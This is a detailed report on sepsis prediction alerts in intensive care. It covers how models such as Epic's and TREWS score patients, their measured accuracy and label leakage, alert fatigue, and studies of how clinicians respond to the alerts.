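# Sepsis alerts in intensive care: alert fatigue, over-reliance, clinician override and fallback when the system fails

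## What is a sepsis prediction model, and how does its score reach the bedside?

A sepsis prediction model is software that uses data in a hospital's electronic health record to estimate how likely a patient is to have sepsis or to develop it soon. When the estimate crosses a threshold chosen by the hospital, the record system sends staff an alert. Sepsis is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. International guidelines strongly recommend screening for it, and hospitals have widely adopted automated tools as a result (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

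Staff who receive many false alerts may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. The opposite risk is over-reliance, in which staff trust the software too much. They may then treat a patient who does not have sepsis, or be reassured by the lack of an alert when a patient does have it.

### Sepsis and the SOFA score

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. A patient with pneumonia whose organs work normally does not have sepsis. A task force of 19 specialists published this definition, known as Sepsis-3, in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016).

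To measure organ dysfunction, the task force used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that intensive care doctors already knew. It gives each of six organ systems between 0 points (normal) and 4 (severe failure). The lung score depends on the oxygen in the blood relative to the oxygen the patient breathes, the circulation score on blood pressure and the drugs needed to support it, and the brain score on a standard scale of consciousness. The clotting score depends on platelets, the liver score on bilirubin, and the kidney score on creatinine and urine output. A patient with suspected infection meets the criteria when the total rises at least 2 points above its usual level. For example, she meets them if her mean arterial pressure drops to 64 mm Hg and her creatinine climbs from 0.9 to 1.6 mg/dL, because each change adds one point. Patients with suspected infection and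 a score of 2 or more have about a 10% risk of dying in hospital. In septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, the patient needs drugs to maintain her blood pressure and has raised blood lactate even after adequate fluids. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

The older definition required infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation (the SIRS criteria), which were abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing and white cell count. Singer and colleagues dropped it because many hospital patients show these signs without ever having an infection, and because one in eight intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure had fewer than two of them.

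No laboratory test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers who build or check a model have to infer it from records. Wong and colleagues, for example, counted infection as "suspected" when a clinician had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics around the same time. Such a rule leaves out septic patients whom nobody recognised or treated, so the model is measured partly against the judgement of the clinicians it is supposed to help.

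The standard for identifying sepsis is also about to change. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) revised SOFA for the first time in 30 years in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using data from 1,319 intensive care units (ICUs) in nine countries. The new version accounts for newer forms of breathing and circulatory support. Because Sepsis-3 uses the original score, Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) advise scoring patients with both versions for a period, in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*.

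### How much delay matters

An alert is worth sending only if earlier treatment helps, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the tone of the guidelines suggests. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antibiotics, ideally within one hour of recognition, for possible or confirmed septic shock and for probable or definite sepsis without shock. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if concern about infection persists. The guideline panel rated the evidence for all of these time limits as very low certainty.

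Much of that evidence compares patients whom doctors happened to treat sooner with those treated later. In 4,792 ICU patients at 40 German hospitals, *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control* found that deaths within 28 days rose by 0.42% for each hour of delay. But it found no significant difference between treatment in the first hour and at one to three or three to six hours. Harm was clear only after six hours, when the odds of death were 41% higher.

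Emergency department studies disagree on whether earlier antibiotics are linked to fewer deaths. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* covered 15,317 patients. Of those given antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. Adjusting for how ill the patients were removed most of that gap, leaving early treatment associated with a hazard of death about 6% lower. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* found no link between delay and death. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pooled 11 observational studies of the one-hour target and estimated 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a range of uncertainty from 57 fewer to 16 more. The Japanese panel advises against a one-hour target, partly because the pressure to meet it may lead to unnecessary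 broad-spectrum antibiotics.

These findings are much stronger evidence for avoiding delays of many hours than for saving a few minutes. An alert that moves antibiotics from the eighth hour to the second has a plausible benefit, but one that arrives twenty minutes before the doctor would have acted anyway has little benefit, and a false alert can do harm.

### From vital signs to treatment

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman is in an ICU two days after bowel surgery. The table shows the steps from her monitor data to her treatment and marks where a person makes a decision.

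| Step | What happens | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Her heart rate reaches 112 and her blood pressure falls. A blood sample goes to the laboratory. | The nurse decides which monitor readings to file; the doctor decides which tests to order. |
| Record | The record system stores the readings and results. | None |
| Score | The model recalculates her risk, which rises from 12 to 38 out of 100. | None |
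| Threshold | The score passes the hospital's alert threshold of 35. | The hospital chose 35 before the system went live. |
| Message | An alert appears in her record. | The hospital chose its form, and how long to suppress repeats. |
| Recipient | Her nurse sees it. | The hospital chose who receives it; the nurse decides whether to call the doctor. |
| Assessment | The doctor examines her and reviews the wound, the drains and the trend in her results. | The doctor decides whether infection is likely. |
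| Treatment | The team takes cultures and starts antibiotics and fluids. | The doctor decides on each part, or records a reason to withhold it. |

The software depends on human choices at both ends of this chain. It can use only what staff have measured. The current version of the most widely used American model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, and its developer advises hospitals to disregard them. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count available.

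Setting the threshold means choosing how many false alerts to accept for each case found, and the same threshold performs differently at different hospitals. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many more cases than it intended, or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

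SCCM suggests, on low-certainty evidence, that staff from several professions meet at the bedside after a positive screen, in a "sepsis huddle". In *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose sending the alert to the patient's own team with a plot of the trend and the time within which they should respond.

The assessment turns a score into a diagnosis. Infection could cause our patient's fast pulse and low blood pressure, but so could bleeding, dehydration or pain. An alert alone establishes only that sepsis is possible. If she is not in shock, the guideline allows the doctor up to three hours to investigate. If she is in shock, treatment should start at once.

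Treatment follows a standard set of measures, or bundle. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026) lists five: a lactate measurement, blood cultures (before antibiotics where feasible), broad-spectrum antibiotics, intravenous fluid, and drugs to raise the blood pressure. For a patient with signs of poor blood flow, SCCM suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg woman. The 2026 guidelines grade each measure separately and leave more to clinical judgement than the original bundle did, so a doctor who accepts the alert still has several decisions to make.

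### Rule-based screens and learned models

The simplest screens apply a fixed rule that experts wrote, such as sending an alert when two of the four SIRS signs are present. Anyone can check such a rule by hand, and it is the same in every hospital. SIRS is no longer part of the definition of sepsis, but SCCM still lists it among the scores it recommends for screening. Fixed rules ignore differences between patients, so a heart rate of 95 counts the same in a frightened man of 30 as in a woman of 80 whose pulse is normally 60.

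A learned model derives its weights from the records of past patients. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), such models typically use dozens to hundreds of variables and can capture combinations that a simple score misses. However, they may lose accuracy in a new setting and need monitoring after installation. With a learned model, it is also harder for a nurse to see why the score went up.

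The most prominent example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Version 1, released in 2018, used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient data and converts the sum into a probability. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. Version 2, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Both versions produce a score from 0 to 100, which the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study recalculated every 15 minutes. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

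Three other models from academic health systems recur in the research. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins analyses vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes, and displays an explanation with each alert. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, report that thousands of clinicians there have adopted it in routine care. COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, and Sepsis Watch, from Duke University, both use deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks. Wong and colleagues class all three as frontier models, with better reported accuracy than Epic's, and distinguish them from the tools hospitals more commonly use.

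### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that a model flags 24 of those 40 along with 163 of the other 960.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop sepsis, here 24 of 187, or 13%. Wong and colleagues measured similar proportions for version 2 of Epic's model at the University of Michigan. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers PPV.

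The number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must assess to find one true case within a stated time. In the example, it is 187 divided by 24, or about 8, over the whole hospital stay. At Michigan, with every score above the threshold counted as an alert, the number rose from 8 for sepsis at any point in the stay to 35 for sepsis within 12 hours and 69 for sepsis within four hours.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. At 0.5 the model does no better than chance. Michigan's figure of 0.82 means that the patient with sepsis had the higher score in 82% of such pairs. AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how rare sepsis is, so it can be high even when most alerts are false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 and the PPV was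 20%.

### What differs in intensive care

Emergency department staff are constantly interrupted and do not know their patients, so an alert may be their first hint of sepsis. On a general ward, hours can pass between sets of observations, and the software may detect a change in laboratory results before anyone returns to the bed. ICU patients have continuous monitoring and a nurse close by, so staff are less likely to learn something new from an alert.

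Most ICU patients also have abnormal results, whether or not they have sepsis. A patient on a ventilator after major surgery, with drugs supporting her blood pressure, scores SOFA points even without an infection. Sepsis is more common in the ICU, which by itself should improve PPV. If 100 of the 1,000 patients in the example had sepsis and the model still flagged the same percentages of patients with and without sepsis, PPV would rise from 13% to 28%. But the model would probably flag more than 17% of ICU patients without sepsis, because nearly all of them have abnormal results. Long stays also create more opportunities for alerts, since a model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient, and any of them could cross the threshold.

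Many ICU patients are already on antibiotics, so the treatment that an alert is meant to hasten may have already begun. Antibiotics also make an infection harder to confirm with a blood culture. De Pascale and colleagues cite a study of patients sampled before and after their first antibiotics, in which the share of positive blood cultures fell from 31.4% to 19.4%. A negative culture after an alert in the ICU is therefore weak evidence that the alert was false.

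Little is known about how well the models cope with all this. Wong and colleagues did not report ICU patients separately. They cite earlier research suggesting that prediction works better for early sepsis in the emergency department than on wards or in ICUs, and their own results were better at the sites where more cases began in the emergency department.

Sepsis alerts also compete for the nurse's attention with bedside monitors, which sound an alarm whenever a reading such as heart rate or oxygen level leaves its limits. The nurse has to look at once when a monitor sounds. A sepsis alert warns of a risk over the coming hours, and it may be based on the same readings that set off the monitor ten minutes earlier.

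## How accurate are the alerts?

Most sepsis alerts are false, even when the model ranks patients well, because few people who come to hospital have sepsis. Wong and colleagues' results for version 2 of Epic's model at the University of Michigan were close to the earlier example of 1,000 patients. There, 41 of every 1,000 hospital encounters (emergency visits as well as admissions) involved sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the model flagged about 25 of the 41, but also 163 of the other 959, so its PPV was 13%. Its specificity, the share of encounters without sepsis that it left unflagged, was 83%.

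After such an alert, a patient's chance of having sepsis is 13%, up from 4% before it. That is enough to justify checking the patient, but hardly enough to justify antibiotics by itself. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model could flag no more than 25 of the 959 patients without sepsis, which would require a specificity above 97%.

The lack of an alert offers limited reassurance that a patient does not have sepsis. Of the 812 patients the model did not flag, 98% did not have sepsis, but neither did 96% of all patients. The model missed 16 patients with sepsis, two in five of all the cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of version 1 in two county emergency departments, found that random alerts would have had a similar specificity and left a similar share of unflagged patients free of sepsis.

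### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues collected 227,091 encounters, of which 7,401 involved sepsis, from the period just after each of four health systems switched to version 2 of the model. All four had tuned it on their own past patients. The researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases so that they could compare the number of false alerts at the same detection rate. The figures cover only patients who had a usable score before they met the criteria for sepsis.

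| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | Specificity | PPV | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A hospital cannot calculate its PPV from a published AUROC unless it also knows its own sepsis rate and alert threshold.

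The researchers also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 and its PPV between 7% and 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. This is the fairest available comparison of the two versions because only the model differs.

Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Wong and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, since such cases are easier to predict. The model probably also did better there because many patients were never very ill. The median encounter at both lasted about five hours, so most patients went home from the emergency department.

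A second large test shows how much these patients can raise the AUROC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine acute hospitals in the northeastern United States. In 68% of encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of the higher figure comes from distinguishing septic patients from people with problems such as a sprained wrist, which doctors can do without help. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts for the admitted patients, more than a third of them would have triggered an alert, and about one in five of those had sepsis.

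Testing a model while staff are using it can inflate its measured accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians. At 60% sensitivity, their PPV was 20%, well within the range at the other four systems, so the effect probably does not explain much of version 2's performance.

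Raising the threshold reduces false alerts only up to a point. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Counting patients or counting scores

Most of the figures above count each encounter as a single case, which the model either flags in time or does not. In the last column of the table, each score is assessed separately, which makes the same model look far worse.

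Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after admission, and her score passes the threshold at hour 10 and stays there. A count per patient gives the model one correct prediction, made 20 hours early. A count per score gives it 80 predictions, one every 15 minutes, and only the last 16 are correct if a correct prediction means sepsis within the next four hours. Another patient, who stays above the threshold for a day but never develops sepsis, adds one false alert to the count per patient and 96 to the count per score.

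Sensitivity also falls when each score is judged separately. If a patient's score passes the threshold only once, an hour before sepsis begins, the model has caught the case, but 15 of the 16 scores from the four hours before sepsis count as misses. At Michigan, sensitivity fell from 60% to 25%, and positive predictive value from 13% to 2%, when each score was judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

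The right count depends on what staff do with an alert. If the hospital uses it to put a patient on a watchlist for the rest of her stay, the count per patient is reasonable, and staff at the four systems would assess between four and eight alerts for each case. If a nurse must respond to every alert as though sepsis were imminent, the count per score is closer to her experience. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours, so the number she receives falls between the two counts.

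The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one when evaluated per patient, compared with 0.62 and 24 when evaluated per score.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count per patient is biased as well as different. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so an alert two days too early did not count. For a patient without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of these patients left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert.

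The argument is sound, but 0.62 is probably too low as a general estimate. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 when they judged each score over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight. Tuttle's team used Epic's general version of the model, without local tuning. They also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. Giving everyone higher scores in the early hours, when most sepsis begins, can raise the measured accuracy when researchers pool all the scores, but not when they calculate it hour by hour.

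### Version 1 and the dispute with Epic

Hundreds of American hospitals had installed version 1 of Epic's model before outside researchers had tested it adequately. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. Some news reports, including one by Tech Brew (2021), misread the AUROC as meaning that the model was correct 63% of the time.

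Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients whom the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all cases, who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers cited this number as evidence of how little the model added to ordinary care, while Epic cited the same 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both readings are fair, but staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

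Epic objected mainly to the threshold of 6. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher value for ward doctors and nurses. It also said that hospitals need to analyse and tune the model before using it. However, 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases than the 67% missed at 6, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

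A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explained this in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used federal surveillance criteria, or a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and mattered little to patients or hospitals, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

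Later research supports the lower estimate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of version 1, which many organisations still use. The studies covered 922,754 cases in total, and the pooled AUROC was 0.65. Results varied so widely between hospitals that this average is a poor guide to accuracy at any one of them.

### Learning from the doctor's suspicion

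A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate measurement and perhaps antibiotics. These orders enter the patient's record, and a model that uses them can raise the patient's risk score in response. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis some hours later, the model appears to have predicted it, although the doctor already suspected it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's input data include information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

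*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much version 1 depended on such information. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

With every score up to discharge included, the model had an AUROC of 0.87 and caught 79% of cases. When the researchers removed scores recorded after the patient met the criteria, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the model caught 38% of cases. When they also removed scores recorded after the first order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, and the model caught one case in five.

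Some accounts instead give a figure of 53%, which comes from a narrower test that excluded only scores recorded after a blood culture order. This figure is an AUROC of 0.53, but the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes it as the share of septic patients who received higher scores.

Leakage does not explain the whole fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues' simple comparison model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders, also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model has less data before the first order. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and drug orders in their records at that point, against 79 when they met the criteria. The method may have lowered the AUROC further, because the researchers used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis often had only a few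 hours of scores before the first order, while most patients without sepsis stayed for days and had more time to reach a high score.

Version 2 loses much less accuracy in this kind of test. When Wong and colleagues excluded all scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems. For the cases it caught, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Seven hours could change a patient's outcome if staff acted on the alert, but the evidence on antibiotic timing gives less reason to expect much benefit from 1.4 hours.

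The results from Mass General Brigham are less clear. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding scores recorded after a culture or antibiotic order made no difference, and Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not become significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. But when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That result deserves more weight than they give it, because lactate was the most common first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in Kamran's study, in 47% of sepsis cases. Part of the fall may come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis, since a measure of precision rose at the same time, as it would if a larger share of them had sepsis. Version 2 clearly depends less on clinicians' suspicion than version 1 did, but it may still depend on it somewhat.

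### Three definitions of sepsis

The Michigan dispute was partly about what to count as sepsis, and the same question affects version 2. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three common definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual definition in research and the one the hospitals had used to train the model. SEP-1 is the basis for federal reporting on hospital quality. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is. The PPV and warning times below are for the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts.

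| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients by risk most accurately under SEP-1, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3. The definitions also date the onset of sepsis differently. Sepsis-3 uses the time of the first culture or antibiotic, while SEP-1 uses the time when signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction are both present, so the same alert can be early under one definition and late under another.

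The differences were largest for patients who came into hospital after a planned operation. Among them the AUROC was 0.91 under SEP-1, 0.84 under Sepsis-3 and 0.60 under the Adult Sepsis Event. These figures are rough because the group had only 55 to 210 cases, depending on the definition. Even so, a surgical unit could rate the same model excellent or nearly useless depending on the definition it chose.

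Comparisons between studies need the same caution. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63 in the 2021 study and 0.82 in the 2026 one, but the researchers had changed the definition of sepsis as well as the model.

### Accuracy inside the ICU

Dutta and colleagues reported results for ICU patients separately, which Wong and colleagues did not. They judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. If one score that preceded sepsis and one that did not are picked at random, the score that preceded sepsis will be the lower of the two about one time in ten in the emergency department and one time in four in the ICU.

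They attribute the decline to how similar ICU patients are. Emergency departments treat patients with everything from minor injuries to septic shock, so the model can easily separate high risk from low. Nearly everyone in an ICU is at high risk, so their scores are closer together.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of version 1's performance at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. The study compared whole hospitals, so it supports the ICU finding only indirectly.

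An AUROC of 0.76 is not enough to work out how many ICU alerts are false. Sepsis is more common in the ICU, which raises the share of alerts that are correct (the PPV), but the model ranks patients less accurately there, which lowers it. An ICU needs to count its own true and false alerts, because a hospital-wide figure is based mostly on patients unlike its own.

Models built for intensive care might do better. Dutta and colleagues cite DeepAISE, a model from Emory University with an AUROC of 0.90 in ICU patients, but its developers had tested it only on past records. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* mentions several studies of models that predicted sepsis 4 to 12 hours before conventional scores, and notes the same limitation. Good results on past records are weak evidence unless the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had begun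 to act. Version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.87 on past records when Kamran and colleagues included those scores.

Little of this research concerns patients who develop sepsis late in a long stay. Tuttle and colleagues recorded no cases after the first three and a half days. In the four-system study, the median case at each site met the criteria within nine hours of arrival. Researchers have measured the model's accuracy mostly on patients very different from an ICU patient who develops a new infection in her second week, while on a ventilator and already taking antibiotics.

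## How do clinicians respond to the alerts?

Reported response rates range from 3% to 89%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how alerts reach staff and what researchers count as a response. A clinician may notice an alert, record a judgement on it or change the patient's treatment because of it, and most studies measure only one of these.

### An icon and a text page in the ICU

*Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (Harrison, 2017) measured how clinicians responded to sepsis alerts in the medical ICU of the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. The unit's record viewer, AWARE, displayed a yellow icon when its rules detected severe sepsis. The icon did not interrupt clinicians, so they could notice it only while looking at the viewer. For comparison, the researchers sent the same clinicians simulated sepsis alerts by text page, at most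 three per shift. They asked the clinicians to acknowledge both kinds of alert by email.

Clinicians acknowledged 5 of 148 alerts from the record system (3%), after a median of 274 minutes. They acknowledged 80 of 156 text pages (51%), after a median of 2 minutes.

The gap between 3% and 51% is too wide to attribute to chance, but the two response times can't be reliably compared because only three people sent the five replies to the icons, and the middle half of their response times ran from about two hours to more than eight. Harrison concluded that there were too few replies to test whether one method was faster. The study was also small. Of the unit's 40 clinicians, 13 signed up and 12 took part, and the researchers stopped after two of the planned four weeks, partly because of feedback from the participants.

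The study design also favoured the text page. A page reaches the clinician directly and prompts a reply, whereas someone who noticed the icon had to leave the viewer and write an email. A doctor who saw the icon and treated the patient but sent no email counted as not responding. The study also counted icons that had turned from yellow to green, which needed no action because staff had already completed the first set of sepsis treatments.

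In this study, ICU clinicians rarely acknowledged a silent icon by email, even though they had volunteered to do so and had received a reminder the evening before. This low response rate does not show that they overlooked 97% of the patients with severe sepsis. The quick replies to the pages show that a page gets attention. But because the simulated alerts led to no treatment, the study could not test whether paging gets antibiotics to septic patients any sooner.

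### Nearly nine in ten alerts answered

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, also uses a silent icon, in the clinician's patient list, but its response rate was far higher. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (2021), Henry, Adams and colleagues followed its use at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*.

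TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 encounters in emergency departments and on hospital units. A doctor or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner or physician assistant) could click the icon, see why the system had flagged the patient, and record whether the patient had sepsis. They did so for 89% of flagged patients, including 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They agreed with the alert in 38% of the cases they evaluated. Henry and colleagues contrast the 89% with response rates of 6% to 45% for earlier decision support tools.

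Several differences from the Mayo study could explain the result. Clinicians answered within the patient's chart instead of by email. Nurses could screen an alert first and pass it to a doctor. Before each launch, a team taught staff how the tool worked and recruited local clinicians to promote it. After launch, weekly emails reported how each unit was using it. The alerts were also fairly accurate, with about one in four flagged patients meeting the researchers' criteria for sepsis. At one 285-bed hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS had replaced a pop-up based partly on SIRS signs, so staff there may have welcomed it as an improvement.

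The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these influences. The developers of TREWS carried out the study, and two of them, along with Johns Hopkins University, are entitled to revenue from the company that licenses the system.

The researchers looked for predictors of a response among 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day after it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours. After adjustment for other factors, clinicians in the emergency department were 22% more likely to respond within three hours than those elsewhere, and clinicians who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely to do so than those who had not. A prompt response was also more likely for patients over 70 and during the day shift, and less likely when the same unit had a high number of alerts in the previous 24 hours.

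The patient's condition made little difference to whether clinicians answered an alert, but they were more likely to reject a correct one when the patient lacked typical signs of sepsis or was severely ill overall. They also rejected correct alerts more often in the evening and overnight.

ICU doctors might reject more correct alerts than doctors elsewhere, because most ICU patients are severely ill. This is an inference, because TREWS sent few alerts outside the emergency department and the researchers could not analyse types of inpatient unit separately.

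### Who finds the alerts useful?

Clinicians can respond to an alert without learning anything from it. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) surveyed staff at a Philadelphia teaching hospital about each alert within six hours of their receiving it. The alerts were for patients outside the ICU and came from a machine-learning system that had been running for five months. The system sent 362 alerts over six weeks, and 180 nurses and 107 providers (doctors and advanced practice providers) responded to the survey.

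| Response within six hours of the alert | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new on assessing the patient | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
| Changed the patient's management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Ginestra and colleagues describe clinicians' overall view of the system as poor. This is consistent with the TREWS results, because a doctor who records "no sepsis" within an hour counts as a success in a study of response but may well call the same alert unhelpful in a survey. The Philadelphia figures exclude about half of the nurses and 70% of the providers, who did not reply. If the staff who ignored the alert also ignored the survey, the situation is worse than reported.

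Nurses found the alerts more useful than providers did, probably because fewer nurses already suspected sepsis. A nurse can also act on a vague warning by checking the patient more often or calling a doctor, while a doctor has to decide whether to start treatment. An earlier conference report on the same system, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, fits this explanation. Staff who liked the alerts mentioned better team communication and more frequent monitoring, while the others complained of alerts for irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about.

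Opinions may also change as the patient's illness develops. In the conference report, the share of providers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours, but only 30 providers answered the later survey, so the 33% represents about ten people.

Staff sometimes act on alerts they do not rate highly. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* summarises a survey of nurses and providers about an older alert. They considered about 80% of the patients stable both before and after the alert, but still changed care for about half of the patients, most often through closer monitoring, basic tests, fluids or antibiotics. Fewer than half of the staff found the alert helpful, and nurses again rated it more highly than providers did.

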